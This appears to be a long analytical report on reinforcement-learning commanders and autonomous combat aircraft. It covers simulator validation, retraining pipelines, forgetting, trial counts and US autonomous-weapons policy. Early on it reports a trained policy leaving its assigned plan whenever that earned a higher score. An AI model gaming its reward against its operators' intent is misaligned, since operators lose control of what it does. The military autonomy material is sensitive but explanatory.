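At first, a simple reward function gave the policy a small bonus for each step towards the target and a small penalty for each step away. It also gave a large bonus for capturing the target in time, adjusted for how many of the policy's units survived.

To make the policy follow a plan, the team added rewards for staying near the assigned path and penalties for leaving it. The reward function grew to more than 200 lines of code with sometimes conflicting goals, and the policy still departed from the plan when that earned a higher score. The team then used a mask to block every order that did not fit the plan, which let them simplify the reward again. Möbius and colleagues report that masking worked better than reward shaping, but give no figures for the comparison.

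The mask also affects what a plan's score means. Let V(plan) be the best return that any policy could achieve within the plan against a given opponent. Then

J_sim(policy, plan) ≤ V(plan)

A low score can mean that the plan is bad or that the policy carries it out badly. If the policy has trained more on frontal attacks than on flanking ones, a frontal plan may score highest for that reason alone.

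A strict mask can also make a good plan look fragile. If a company meets unexpected resistance, a human commander might leave the route for ten minutes and then return to it, but the masked policy cannot. Möbius and colleagues acknowledge that masks can rule out useful deviations like this.

The choice of reward matters even without a plan. In 2023, the team gave one policy two priorities, winning quickly and limiting its own losses, and it attacked differently under each. Limiting losses usually produced the better strategy. The commander should decide which priority is right for a real operation.

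### Training with a rule-based guide

Möbius, Fischer and colleagues (2024) report in *Curriculum Interleaved Online Behavior Cloning for Complex Reinforcement Learning Applications* that training could take up to three weeks and that policies tended to converge on straightforward attacks instead of coordinated ones. They used a curriculum of 12 levels, and the policy had to win 70 per cent of battles at its current highest level before moving up. In the first three levels, a simple rule-based commander also showed it what to do, such as attacking an enemy from the flank.

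Training then maximised

usual objective + β × imitation score

The imitation score is the average logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the guide's order. If that probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the logarithm rises from −2.3 to −0.7. The weight β sets how much imitation counts. It usually started at 2 and fell linearly to zero over 40 million steps.

With this guidance, the policy learned faster and won more often at the harder levels, where it no longer had a guide. Too much guidance reduced performance, because the guide used only simple tactics and a policy that copied it for too long explored too little. A policy guided for 300 million steps did worse than one guided for 100 million, and a high starting value of β helped early in training but led to lower final win rates than a low one.

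### What the 2025 experiments found

The 2025 curriculum began with one attacker and no defenders and ended with up to seven units on each side. The policy took 12 days of training on one GPU and 60 CPUs to reach the last level.

The team first trained the policy without a plan and used heatmaps to see which routes it took most often. They then used those routes to find plans worth testing. An earlier attempt to copy the military hierarchy, with one policy giving orders to others, had failed because the lower-level policies did not balance following orders with responding to their own tactical situation well.

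Möbius and colleagues compared three plans using heatmaps and say such comparisons help users find weak points. They also say the policy handled situations that "closely mimic real-world military engagements". They stress the need for verification and validation but do not compare the simulated battles with real ones, or the policy's choices with those of experienced commanders. The experiments show that a policy can learn to carry out plans in ReLeGSim, but not that ReLeGSim ranks those plans correctly.

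### The US Army's simulated commander

*Peering Through the Fog of War* (Park, Logie and colleagues, 2022) describes a policy from the US Army Research Laboratory that searches for its own plan. The policy was trained on OpSim, the planning simulator that Goecks and colleagues had also used. OpSim connects to the software in which Army staff write their orders, so it can test those orders directly.

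| | ReLeGSim, 2025 | OpSim, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's task | Carry out a plan drawn by a person | Find its own way to reach set objectives |
| Largest force | Seven units on each side | 13 units on each side |
| Opponent | Follows its plan strictly | Follows a plan written by a person |
| Training | 12 days | Two weeks, about a million battles |
| How the team judged it | Simulated success, losses and time, with heatmaps | Videos of its behaviour and 10 simulated battles |

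In the OpSim scenario, an American force has to cross a dry riverbed and seize several objectives. The policy received 37 numbers about each of its 13 units and chose from 14 movement and firing actions. Its reward increased when it destroyed enemy equipment and decreased when its units took losses or were far from their objectives.

Park's team observed that the policy began with random movements. After 30,000 battles it had learned to attack with Apache helicopters, and after 420,000 it was also calling for artillery fire. After about 950,000, it sent an armoured company along a northern route to avoid detection and attack the enemy's artillery early. The human plan differed in both route and timing.

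In the ten test battles, the policy's force destroyed the entire enemy force and kept most of its own units fully capable. But the policy commanded the stronger force in this scenario, and the paper does not report how the human plan performed in the same test. The laboratory's earlier OpSim experiment did include a rule-based commander for comparison.

Even if all ten battles were victories, the true win rate in the simulator could be as low as 69 per cent. The team ran nearly one battle a second during training, so a test of 1,000 battles would have taken about 20 minutes.

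The policy also received the exact state of all its own units, and the terrain and equipment never changed during training. Park and colleagues say a usable version would have to handle unreliable communications, weather and wrong estimates of enemy strength.

The laboratory took a different approach in ARL Battlespace, an abstract war game that leaves out most of the terrain to focus on cooperation and deception. In *Final Report of DEVCOM ARL Director's Future Ventures (FY21)*, Hung, Hare and colleagues (2022) describe its first simple agents, which learned from human players' games through statistical modelling. Hung and colleagues suggest that in uncertain situations, a choice of several nearly optimal plans may help a commander more than a single "optimal" one.

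### What transfer means for a plan

For a drone, the real-world score J_real is an average over repeated flights, but no such average exists for a battle, because it happens once and the enemy will not repeat it under the same conditions.

Even the result of a real battle is weak evidence about the quality of the simulator's advice. If the simulator gives a plan an 80 per cent chance of success, the attack would still fail one time in five if that estimate were exactly right. It is also impossible to find out what would have happened under the rejected plan.

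Transfer here therefore means that a conclusion drawn in the simulator also holds outside it, such as that one plan is better than another or that a plan fails if the enemy holds a certain hill. Möbius and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they needed a strategy that could transfer to real life, rather than the best one in the simulation. Without real test data, staff have to support a claim of transfer indirectly.

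A second simulator can provide some of this evidence, as it did for the Have Remy agents before they flew. For ground combat, testing in a second simulator takes a lot of work. In *Are We Machine Learning Yet?*, van Oijen and Toubman (2021) explain that research teams often build their own simulated worlds, and that policies trained in one do not transfer easily to another. They looked at the websites of nine established military simulation products and found no mention of machine learning.

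### Is the code right, does it match war, and does it help?

Verification checks that the simulator does what its designers intended. Engineers can do this without knowing anything about real war. They can calculate a small battle by hand and compare the result with the simulator's, or run the same battle at different speeds. Reinforcement learning normally runs simulators faster than real time, and Van Oijen and Toubman found that some become inaccurate when run this way. Watching the learned commanders also helped both the German and the American teams find faults in their simulators.

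Validation means checking whether the simulator matches war closely enough for its purpose. Even a perfectly programmed simulator fails if its tanks hit their targets more often than real tanks would. Staff can check some components against measurements, such as how fast a company crosses wet ground on exercise, but they have to rely on experts and history to judge the battle as a whole.

Experts can spot behaviour that makes no military sense. But they may reject a sound tactic because it is unfamiliar, or accept a wrong result because it matches what they were taught.

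Past battles provide real outcomes for testing simulators, but there are few comparable cases. Suppose one simulator gives the attacker in a past battle a 70 per cent chance of winning and another gives 40 per cent. If both seemed equally credible beforehand and the attacker in fact won, the probability that the first simulator is the correct one rises from 50 per cent to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.4), or 64 per cent. One battle is therefore weak evidence for choosing between them, even though their predictions are very different. Developers can also adjust loss rates until a simulator reproduces a known battle, but this does not show that it would predict the next one, especially if the weapons have changed.

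Whether the advice improves a commander's decision is a separate matter. Its value is

average quality of decisions with the advice − average quality of decisions without it

Even an accurate simulator adds nothing if staff would have chosen the same plan without it. Staff can benefit from an inaccurate one if it helps them notice a danger that they then confirm on the map, but it can do harm if they trust it too much.

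A fair trial would give several staffs the same mission, let half of them use the tool, and test all their plans against human opponents in an exercise. It should not use ReLeGSim to score the plans, because staffs who had used it could have fitted their plans to its errors. Neither Möbius and colleagues nor Park and colleagues report such a trial.

### How one uncertain number can reverse the ranking

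A simulator can rank plans correctly without predicting losses exactly. If it underestimates every plan's losses by five vehicles, the order stays the same, but errors that affect one plan more than another can change it.

Suppose a battalion can attack from the front or go round the flank. The frontal attack spends 20 minutes under the defenders' fire. The flank attack spends only 8 minutes under fire but loses 6 vehicles to mines and breakdowns on the way. If the defenders destroy k vehicles per minute, the expected losses are

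frontal = 20 × k

flank = 6 + 8 × k

The staff's best estimate of k is 0.4, but k could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, depending on how well the defenders have dug in. Both plans capture the objective, so the staff prefer the one with lower losses.

| Vehicles lost per minute (k) | Frontal attack | Flank attack | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 7.6 | Frontal |
| 0.4 | 8.0 | 9.2 | Frontal |
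| 0.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 | Equal |
| 0.6 | 12.0 | 10.8 | Flank |

At the best estimate of k, the frontal attack ranks first. If losses typically vary by 3 vehicles from one battle to the next, 1,000 simulated battles give average losses of about 8.0 and 9.2, each accurate to within 0.2. That margin covers chance within the simulator but not error in k, so simulating more battles at the same k would only make the result look more certain.

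Repeating the comparison with different values of k, as a sensitivity analysis, shows that the ranking reverses at k = 0.5. If all values between 0.2 and 0.6 are equally likely, the flank attack is better in a quarter of cases. The frontal attack has the lower average loss, 8.0 vehicles against 9.2, but the higher worst-case loss, 12.0 against 10.8. A commander who cannot risk losing 12 vehicles might therefore choose the flank attack.

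A reconnaissance patrol could settle the choice between the frontal and flank attacks by finding out how well the defenders have dug in. Better information about the mines could also settle it. If the attacker loses 4 vehicles on the flank march instead of 6, the flank attack becomes better once k exceeds 0.33. If the attacker loses 8, the frontal attack is better over the whole range.

Real simulators have many uncertain parameters, and testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten parameters with three values each produce 59,049 combinations. ReLeGSim ran more than 600 times faster than real time in 2022, so a five-hour battle would take about 30 seconds. Running one battle for each combination would take 60 processors about eight hours. Twenty parameters would produce 3.5 billion combinations, so analysts choose a smaller set that covers the range well. Möbius and colleagues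 vary the starting conditions of their battles, but the 2025 paper does not report any test that varies loss rates.

Learned commanders complicate the analysis because the best tactics may also depend on k. Analysts can keep the policy fixed to see what happens when a force prepares for one kind of enemy and meets another, or retrain it for each value to see how good each plan could be if the force knew k in advance. At 12 days per training run, retraining for five values would take one machine two months. Domain randomisation over k would need only one policy, though that policy might perform slightly worse at each value.

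### The case for using it anyway

Finding a weakness requires less of the simulator than predicting a result. If the policy loses because a company's flank is open to fire from a hill, an officer can look at the map and judge whether the danger is real, so the exact win rate hardly matters. Park and colleagues also suggest using the northern route to improve the enemy's plan, so that staff prepare for a better defence.

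The other argument for using a simulator is speed. Thomas Lawhead, a senior Air Force planning official, said that a traditional wargame takes six months to a year to prepare and produces a "Monte Carlo" of one (Heckmann, 2026, *Air Force Leveraging AI for Advanced Wargaming*). A Monte Carlo analysis repeats a simulation many times with random variation, so he meant that a single game shows only one of many possible outcomes. A simulator can test dozens of plans thousands of times each, and people can then examine the few that remain.

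This works best for rejecting plans. One that survives may still, like the Go programs, have a weakness that its simulated opponents never exploited.

### False precision, morale and deception

A success rate of 73.4 per cent is less exact than it looks because it depends on estimated loss rates. A commander who sees only the percentage may give it more weight than an experienced officer's doubts, which aren't expressed as a number. Van Oijen and Toubman accept that results may rest partly on assumptions if the user can see them. Showing the range of results and the loss rate at which the ranking of plans changes would make those assumptions clearer than a single score does.

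Park and colleagues call their policy's plan "unbiased" because the policy learned without human examples, but people chose its reward, its objectives and the strength of every weapon in the simulator. Möbius and colleagues were more careful in 2023, listing poorly defined rewards and biased training data among the reasons learned units may behave unrealistically.

The published descriptions of both simulators cover terrain, weapons, sensors and losses, but not morale. Suppose a real defending company would withdraw after losing a third of its vehicles, while the simulated one fights until it has none left. The simulator will then overestimate the losses from attacking it, and planners may reject a plan that would have worked. Programmers could add a withdrawal rule, but the threshold would be another uncertain number that differs between units and from day to day.

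Deception is harder to add because it depends on what the enemy thinks its opponent believes. ReLeGSim hides undetected units, but the papers do not describe decoys or false reports. A policy trained without them gets no practice at handling false information. Hung and colleagues sketched deception scenarios, including one with a honeypot, a fake computer system that lures an attacker. They treated reasoning about deception as a problem that still needed basic research.

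### WarMatrix and other newer systems

In newer planning tools, "AI" often means something other than a learned commander. Airbus Defence and Space's product leaflet *KITCH* (2025) describes an assistant that uses generative AI to answer questions from military documents and can connect to simulations, but the leaflet does not mention reinforcement learning. In *Enhancing military decision-making through simulation-guided post-training of Large Language Models*, Becker and Rose (2026) of the University of the Bundeswehr Munich use a combat simulation and reinforcement learning to train language models further.

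WarMatrix, the US Air Force's new wargaming system, is meant to include reinforcement learning, but there is no public evidence that its first version does. The Air Force's *WarMatrix* slides describe a planned component that uses "Game Theory & Reinforcement Learning" to generate courses of action. The features listed for the first working version do not include that component. They cover scenario management, checks on whether a plan is physically feasible, commands in ordinary language, and the calculation of battle results by an existing simulation system called AFSIM.

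WarMatrix was first used operationally in a two-week wargame that ended on 27 March 2026. More than 150 people played six moves, each representing 24 hours, according to the U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026). The article does not mention reinforcement learning, and it describes human judgement as central to planning and deciding outcomes. Lawhead had said in January that software could decide outcomes instead of people.

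According to the slides, users cut the time needed to develop wargames and operational plans by 70 to 80 per cent, but this figure does not show whether the plans were any better. The Air Force scheduled the first software release for winter 2026 and a second for spring 2027. Losey (2026) reports in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* that on 30 November a senior Air Force official still described the change as one for the years to come.

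## The VENOM F-16 fleet: data pipelines, continual retraining and retesting

In July 2026 an AI agent flew an ordinary F-16 for the first time. The jet is one of six that the US Air Force and DARPA have converted under the VENOM programme (Viper Experimentation and Next-gen Operations Model; "Viper" is the F-16's nickname). Earlier American dogfighting agents had flown only the X-62A, a single hand-built aircraft.

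A fleet can collect more flight data than one jet, and engineers can use the data to keep retraining the agents. But a retrained agent is new software, so test results from the previous version don't fully apply to it. Engineers therefore spend more of their time retesting an agent if they update it more often.

### Six ordinary fighters

The first three jets reached Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in April 2024, and the last arrived a year later. Pilots began check flights in June 2026, and agents took control in July, according to the U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*. Aerospace America reports that on the first agent-controlled flight, a test pilot took off, handed control to the agent, and then took it back to land the jet.

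The autonomy kit connects an agent to the jet's flight controls and sensors without changing its core software, and the pilot can flip one switch to change between human and AI control (DARPA, 2026). The Aviationist's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026) reports that engineers installed an auto-throttle so that an agent can control thrust, while the F-16's own flight control computer still moves the control surfaces. The hardware should stop an agent from exceeding the aircraft's limits. A pilot is always on board and can start and stop individual algorithms.

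The Air Force plans to run developmental and operational testing at the same time. Developmental testing checks whether a system works as its designers intended, and operational testing checks whether military units can use it in realistic conditions. Combining them saves time, but the operational testers may be judging an agent that the developers are about to change.

Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed the work at DARPA until July 2026, told Aerospace America that the agents will use the same sensors and communications as the operational fleet. He went too far in saying that all earlier DARPA and Air Force research on combat agents had used some kind of stand-in for what a pilot experiences. The X-62A had used a live infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 in April, as El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI* also reports. VENOM will also use stand-ins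 for missiles, called "flyout models", which calculate where a real missile would have gone.

DARPA declined to name the companies that built the agents. It has said that the agents trained through thousands of hours of simulation, but it has not said that they are reinforcement learning policies, so VENOM's agents may include other kinds of software.

### Faster models for larger battles

VENOM supplies the aircraft for DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme (AIR), which is developing agents for beyond-visual-range combat between groups of aircraft. DARPA unveiled AIR in November 2022 as a four-year programme and has invested over $132 million in it. The agents will first fly on crewed F-16s and then on an uncrewed combat aircraft.

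DARPA's *AIR* describes two technical aims for the programme. One is to develop agents that can make tactical decisions together in uncertain and changing conditions. The other is to build fast, accurate models that represent uncertainty and improve automatically as more data arrive.

Speed matters because large battles take a lot of computation. A simulator has to track one pair of aircraft in a one-against-one fight and 28 pairs in a four-against-four battle. Suppose each of the eight aircraft fires four missiles, and a detailed model needs one second of computing time per missile. Simulating just the missiles in a million training battles would take one processor 32 million seconds, or about a year. A model that needed a thousandth of a second per missile would take about nine hours.

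Engineers can get that kind of speed from a surrogate model, which learns to reproduce the results of a slower model or of real tests without repeating the full calculation. Morris reports in *DARPA, Lockheed Team Up for AI-Enabled Weapons Drones* that Lockheed Martin received an 18-month, $4.6 million contract to build surrogate models of aircraft, sensors, electronic warfare and weapons. These models also have to match how real systems perform, because a surrogate trained on an inaccurate model will reproduce its errors.

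A model can represent uncertainty by predicting an interval instead of a single value. If a surrogate model of a missile was trained only on shots below 30,000 feet, it should predict a wider interval when a simulated aircraft fires at 40,000 feet. An agent trained with such a model has less opportunity to exploit a confident but wrong prediction.

DARPA plans to make the flights harder in roughly the order that human pilots train. After basic flying, the agents will practise dogfights, then one-against-one combat at growing distances, then two against two and finally four against four. Valpiani said a new pilot may need one to two years to become proficient at four-against-four combat. The agents will also face electronic warfare, such as jamming. A four-against-four battle needs eight aircraft and the VENOM fleet has six, so ordinary crewed jets or simulated ones will have to fill some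 of the places.

### From a flight recording to a new policy

The VENOM jets carry extra instruments. According to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Air Force advances VENOM programme to test autonomous capabilities*, testers send developers recommendations for improving an agent's behaviour, and the plan included software- and hardware-in-the-loop tests before flight. When DARPA first invited proposals for AIR, it asked for a process that would continuously evolve the AI, Inside Defense reported. DARPA and the Air Force have not published how teams process the flight recordings or which tests an updated agent must pass.

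The steps below therefore describe general engineering practice, illustrated with an invented example. In the example, an agent turns hard after firing a simulated missile, and the jet's radar sometimes loses the target during the turn.

1. **Record the flight.** The jet stores its own state, the agent's commands, the sensor data and the version of the agent that was flying. The target aircraft stores its own position, so the engineers know where it really was.
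2. **Align the clocks.** If two jets approach each other at 600 metres per second and their recorders disagree by 50 milliseconds, the calculated distance between them is wrong by 30 metres. Engineers can shift one recording against the other until the radar's distances best match those calculated from the two positions.
3. **Label the events.** A person or a program marks each missile launch, each lost target and each moment when the pilot took over. The labels show that the radar lost its target in 12 of 40 hard turns.
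4. **Replay the flight in simulation.** The engineers start the simulator from recorded states and feed it the recorded commands. They do this in short stretches, since small errors would otherwise build up. The simulated radar loses the target in only 4 of the 40 turns.
5. **Locate the mismatch.** The simulated jet follows the recorded path closely, so the flight dynamics are probably not at fault. The engineers then give the radar model the recorded positions of both aircraft. It still loses the target only 4 times, so the error is in the radar model.
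6. **Update the simulator.** Twelve losses in 40 turns are consistent with a true rate of about 17 to 47 per cent. The engineers therefore vary the rate across that range in training instead of fixing it at 30 per cent. A residual model would be another way to make the correction. They check the new simulator against flights they did not use to correct it.
7. **Retrain the policy.** Training usually continues from the existing network, which is quicker than starting again.
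8. **Run regression tests.** The new policy repeats the old one's scenarios, so that the engineers can see whether it has lost any abilities.
9. **Approve the update.** Someone other than the developers reviews the results and decides what the new policy may do in flight.
10. **Reload the aircraft.** The crew installs the new version, confirms that it is exactly the one the engineers tested, and keeps the old version in case they need it.

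The replay in step 4 uses the recorded commands so that the two flights stay comparable. If the policy chose its own commands and turned differently, the fault in the radar model would be harder to find.

The ACE teams retrained agents and reprogrammed the X-62A overnight, so parts of this cycle can be fast. In a fleet, if version 7 of the software flies on one jet and version 8 on another, a difference in their results may come from the software, the aircraft or the pilots they faced. Swapping the versions between jets helps separate these causes but requires more flights.

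### What exercises cannot teach

VENOM flights will provide good data on how an F-16 and its sensors behave, but much less on enemy forces, because the opponents will be friendly aircraft. Their pilots will follow training rules, and their radars and jammers may differ from an enemy's.

The simulated missiles create a more basic problem because the jet and the training simulator may use the same flyout model. If they do, their results will match even if the model is wrong, no matter how many simulated shots the engineers record. To check the model, engineers need data from real missile firings, and an enemy's missiles are even harder to measure.

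Annett and Giordano (2026) describe this kind of error in military AI more generally in *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University. They argue that without continuous validation, a system's own outputs, rather than externally checked facts, can come to reinforce its decisions. They write mainly about AI that advises commanders, but the argument also applies to a pipeline in which a simulator helps produce the data that engineers use to correct the simulator.

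Secrecy also reduces the usable data and prevents outsiders from checking the results. The performance of radars, jammers and missiles is often classified, so engineers who could correct a model may not be allowed to see the recordings. Those who are allowed may have to work on isolated computers with less processing power than they use for unclassified training.

Recordings also show only what the old policy did. If it never flew below 5,000 feet in a fight, its data contain nothing about combat there. A retrained policy may learn that low flying scores well in the simulator, and so fly at altitudes where nobody has checked the simulator against flight data. New recordings can correct this only after the new policy has flown.

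An enemy can cause a distribution shift at any time by changing equipment or tactics, as the retrained Go adversaries did by finding new attacks. A new jammer may make the radar lose its target in 60 per cent of hard turns instead of 30. The recordings from Florida would still be accurate records of those flights, but they would no longer represent the conditions the aircraft faces.

### Battlefield data from Ukraine

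Ukraine has far more data from real combat. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month and that drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. Ukraine's battlefield management software, Delta, combines data from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors, electronic warfare equipment and civilian reports. Early in 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry announced that it would let allies train AI models on its combat data.

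This mainly helps to train vision models, not reinforcement learning policies. A vision model learns from pictures that people have labelled, for example by drawing a box around each tank. Training adjusts the model to reduce the error between its answers and the labels, so the data doesn't need to include what the drone did next. CSIS describes automatic target recognition and help with navigation as already routine in Ukraine, but says nobody has fielded a drone that handles a whole mission by itself, from planning its route to striking its target.

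A reinforcement learning policy has to learn the consequences of its own choices. A video of a drone that turned left and was shot down does not show whether it would have survived by turning right. A simulator can test the right turn, but the result is only as accurate as its model of the enemy's weapons. If the recording includes the operator's commands, a policy can also learn by imitating them, but it will copy the operator's mistakes too.

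Combat data can still help reinforcement learning indirectly, by making the simulator more realistic. Real footage shows how targets look through smoke or under camouflage, and how often a camera misses them. Records of jamming show where drones lose their links and for how long. Engineers can use this data to set the ranges for domain randomisation.

Even so, the data have gaps. A drone that loses its link may never send back the recording that would explain why. If 100 drones set out and 60 return usable recordings, a failure rate calculated from those 60 could be much too low. Data from small drones over a land front are also of little use in predicting how an F-16's radar will perform in long-range combat between fighters.

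### How retraining erases old skills

Training a neural network on something new can make it lose behaviours it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This happens because the same weights help produce many behaviours, so changing them for one situation also changes how the network behaves in others.

A rule with only two weights shows how this works. Suppose an agent decides how many seconds before impact to turn away from a missile:

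turn time = a + b × s

Here s is the missile's speed on a simple scale, and training adjusts a and b. The agent has learned a = 2 and b = 1, so it correctly turns 3 seconds before impact for a slow missile (s = 1) and 4 seconds before impact for a medium one (s = 2).

The enemy then introduces a fast missile (s = 3) that turns poorly, so the best time is 3 seconds, but the agent's rule gives 5. Engineers retrain the agent on the new missile alone, using gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Because s = 3, b has three times the effect of a and changes three times as much. Training stops at a = 1.8 and b = 0.4, which gives 3 seconds.

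| Missile | Correct turn time | Before retraining | After retraining on the fast missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (s = 1) | 3 s | 3 s | 2.2 s |
| Medium (s = 2) | 4 s | 4 s | 2.6 s |
| Fast (s = 3) | 3 s | 5 s | 3 s |

The agent now turns too late for both old missiles. It scores perfectly in its new training scenario, where nothing reveals the loss.

Mixing old scenarios with new ones during retraining, the usual remedy, would not be enough here because a straight-line rule cannot fit the correct turn times for all three missiles. The rule with the smallest squared error turns at 3.33 seconds every time, which is still too late for the medium missile. A network with more weights could fit all three, so engineers need both a library of old scenarios and a network large enough to handle them together.

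This remedy is fairly easy in simulation because engineers can rerun old scenarios at any time. The Go defender that trained on a mixture of new attacks and ordinary self-play kept its defences against earlier attackers, which is some evidence that the remedy works. But training takes longer as the library of scenarios grows, and engineers eventually have to decide whether to keep training against an old enemy missile.

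Correcting the simulator also changes the old scenarios. If a policy won 90 per cent of its fights before the radar correction and its successor wins 85 per cent after it, the new policy may be no worse, because the correction may have made the fights harder. A fair regression test runs both policies in the corrected simulator from the same starting positions.

That comparison requires about 680 independent fights with each version if engineers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall in win rate from 90 to 85 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A simulator can run those fights in minutes, but flying them would take months.

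### How many trials a retrained policy needs

For dangerous failures, such as crossing a safety limit or firing at the wrong aircraft, testers usually want to show that the failure rate is below some maximum. Suppose a retrained policy completes n trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of that happening would be

(1 − p)^n

Claiming with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p requires an n large enough to bring this chance down to 5 per cent or less. For a rate of 1 per cent, that means 0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = 298.1. The policy therefore needs 299 trials in a row without a failure. Dividing 3 by p gives a convenient approximation, in this case 300.

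| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Flights needed at 17 trials each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2 |
| 5% | 59 | 4 |
| 1% | 299 | 18 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 177 |

The last column uses the rate at which the Have Remy agents flew test points on the X-62A. At that rate, six jets flying three times each would complete enough trials for the 1 per cent claim. This is practical for a simple test that one aircraft can repeat many times in a flight, but large battles would require many more flights. If eight aircraft could fight four battles per group flight, 299 battles would require 75 group flights, or 600 individual flights.

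If the testers decide in advance to allow one failure, they need 473 trials instead of 299 to support the same claim. They cannot fix a fault partway through and continue the count, because the corrected policy is a different policy. Even a good policy can fail the test, since one with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent has about a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 299 trials.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the situations in which the policy will be used. Testers who repeat one encounter 299 times in clear weather learn very little about how the policy performs in cloud or under jamming. They also cannot use trials against friendly pilots to establish a failure rate against an enemy who is looking for the policy's weaknesses.

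Testers can run enough simulated trials to rule out much smaller failure rates. A policy that completes 300,000 simulated fights without a failure probably fails less than once in 100,000 fights, but that estimate applies only to the simulator. If the simulator omits the cause of a failure, more trials won't reveal it. Testers can use the simulator to search for rare failures and flights to check its predictions.

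They can also reuse some earlier test results after each update if an independent safety system stays the same. The VENOM hardware that keeps an agent within the aircraft's limits does not change when the agent's network does, so earlier tests of that hardware remain useful. But the hardware cannot stop a policy from choosing the wrong target or forgetting how to evade an old missile.

### The American rule on changed systems

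The main US policy on this subject is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines a weapon system as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself once an operator has switched it on. A system that attacks only targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous. The testing rules cover both kinds, but the strictest approval rules apply only to certain autonomous systems.

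Once a system has passed its initial operational tests, the directive requires appropriate verification and testing of any further changes to ensure that they have not degraded critical safety features. Testers should use automated tools, including simulation, whenever feasible. The Pentagon's director of operational testing can require more tests for each new or revised operating state (the system's status at a given moment). If a change affects how the system moves between states, the whole system may need further operational testing.

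This language fits conventional software better than a neural network. For example, retraining a drone with three operating states (searching, tracking and attacking) may leave those states and the rules for moving between them unchanged, but still change how the drone flies and which objects it recognises in each state. The general duty to test changes still applies, but the directive leaves it to testers to set a failure rate, a number of trials or a minimum share of flights.

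A change can also require new approval. Some autonomous weapons, such as those that only defend a base or vehicle against incoming attacks under an operator's supervision, are exempt. Others need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ enough to fall outside the earlier approval. An ordinary weekly update might not need new approval, but an update for a new kind of target might. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

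The directive also requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram an AI system with new data. Before fielding, reviewers must verify that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly enough. A force that never updated its policies would therefore not meet the standard either.

This does not mean that VENOM's agents need approval for fielding now. The directive defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, and excludes tests and experiments. The question of approval will arise if the agents move to combat drones, as DARPA plans.

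On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum also reversed several oversight requirements from the Biden administration. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. As of early December, the 2023 directive still appears to be the latest public version.

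Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon in June how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking US troops by mistake. He warned in his letter that an adversary could manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause an incident. Congress may add its own rules. A Senate panel approved a proposal, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

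### Ender's Foundry and the pressure for speed

The Pentagon wants to connect simulation and operations more closely across the armed forces. Ender's Foundry, one of seven "pace-setting projects" in its January 2026 AI strategy, is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation and the feedback loops that connect simulation to development and operations, so that US forces stay ahead of adversaries that also use AI.

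Ender's Foundry aims to shorten the time it takes, in the pipeline above, to turn a recording into a better simulator and a better policy. The strategy describes it in one sentence, which doesn't name a simulator, a policy or a standard for retesting. That sentence is evidence of what the Pentagon wants to speed up, but not that a faster loop produces policies that work in combat.

Other Pentagon initiatives also favour speed. Project Agincourt, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in September 2026, is preparing a new Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a 30 November memo requires the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, and that the command's approved mission includes rapidly building and adapting uncrewed systems. In an October letter, the project's leaders wrote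 that competitions, exercises and combat performance would decide which systems grow (MeriTalk, *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*). Combat is the most realistic test available, but it reveals a fault only after the force has begun to rely on the system.

Hegseth's September memo on counter-drone weapons goes further. It tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and allows interim approvals when tests suggest the risk is low or manageable. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the armed services cannot repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change" creates new risk. Whether a retrained policy gets a new review therefore depends on what counts as a material change. A retrained network can have the same size, inputs and purpose as the old one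 but behave differently in a rare situation, and engineers may not know whether the risk has changed until they test it.

The case for fast retraining and retesting is strong when the enemy adapts quickly. Suppose an enemy changes its jamming every six weeks. If a force needs two weeks to diagnose the change and retrain its drones, and two more to retest them, its policy is up to date for only two weeks in every six. If retesting takes three days instead, the policy is up to date for about three and a half weeks.

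The choice between the shorter and longer tests depends on what the other 11 days would have found. Suppose the force loses two extra drones a day while its drones are outdated, or 22 over those 11 days. If skipping the longer test adds a 10 per cent chance of missing a fault that would destroy 300 drones, the expected loss is 30 drones, so the longer test is better. If commanders would notice the fault after 100 losses, the expected loss is only 10, so the shorter test is better. This calculation works for lost drones, but not for an attack on friendly troops or civilians, where a commander may reasonably refuse to accept the added risk to avoid a few days' delay.

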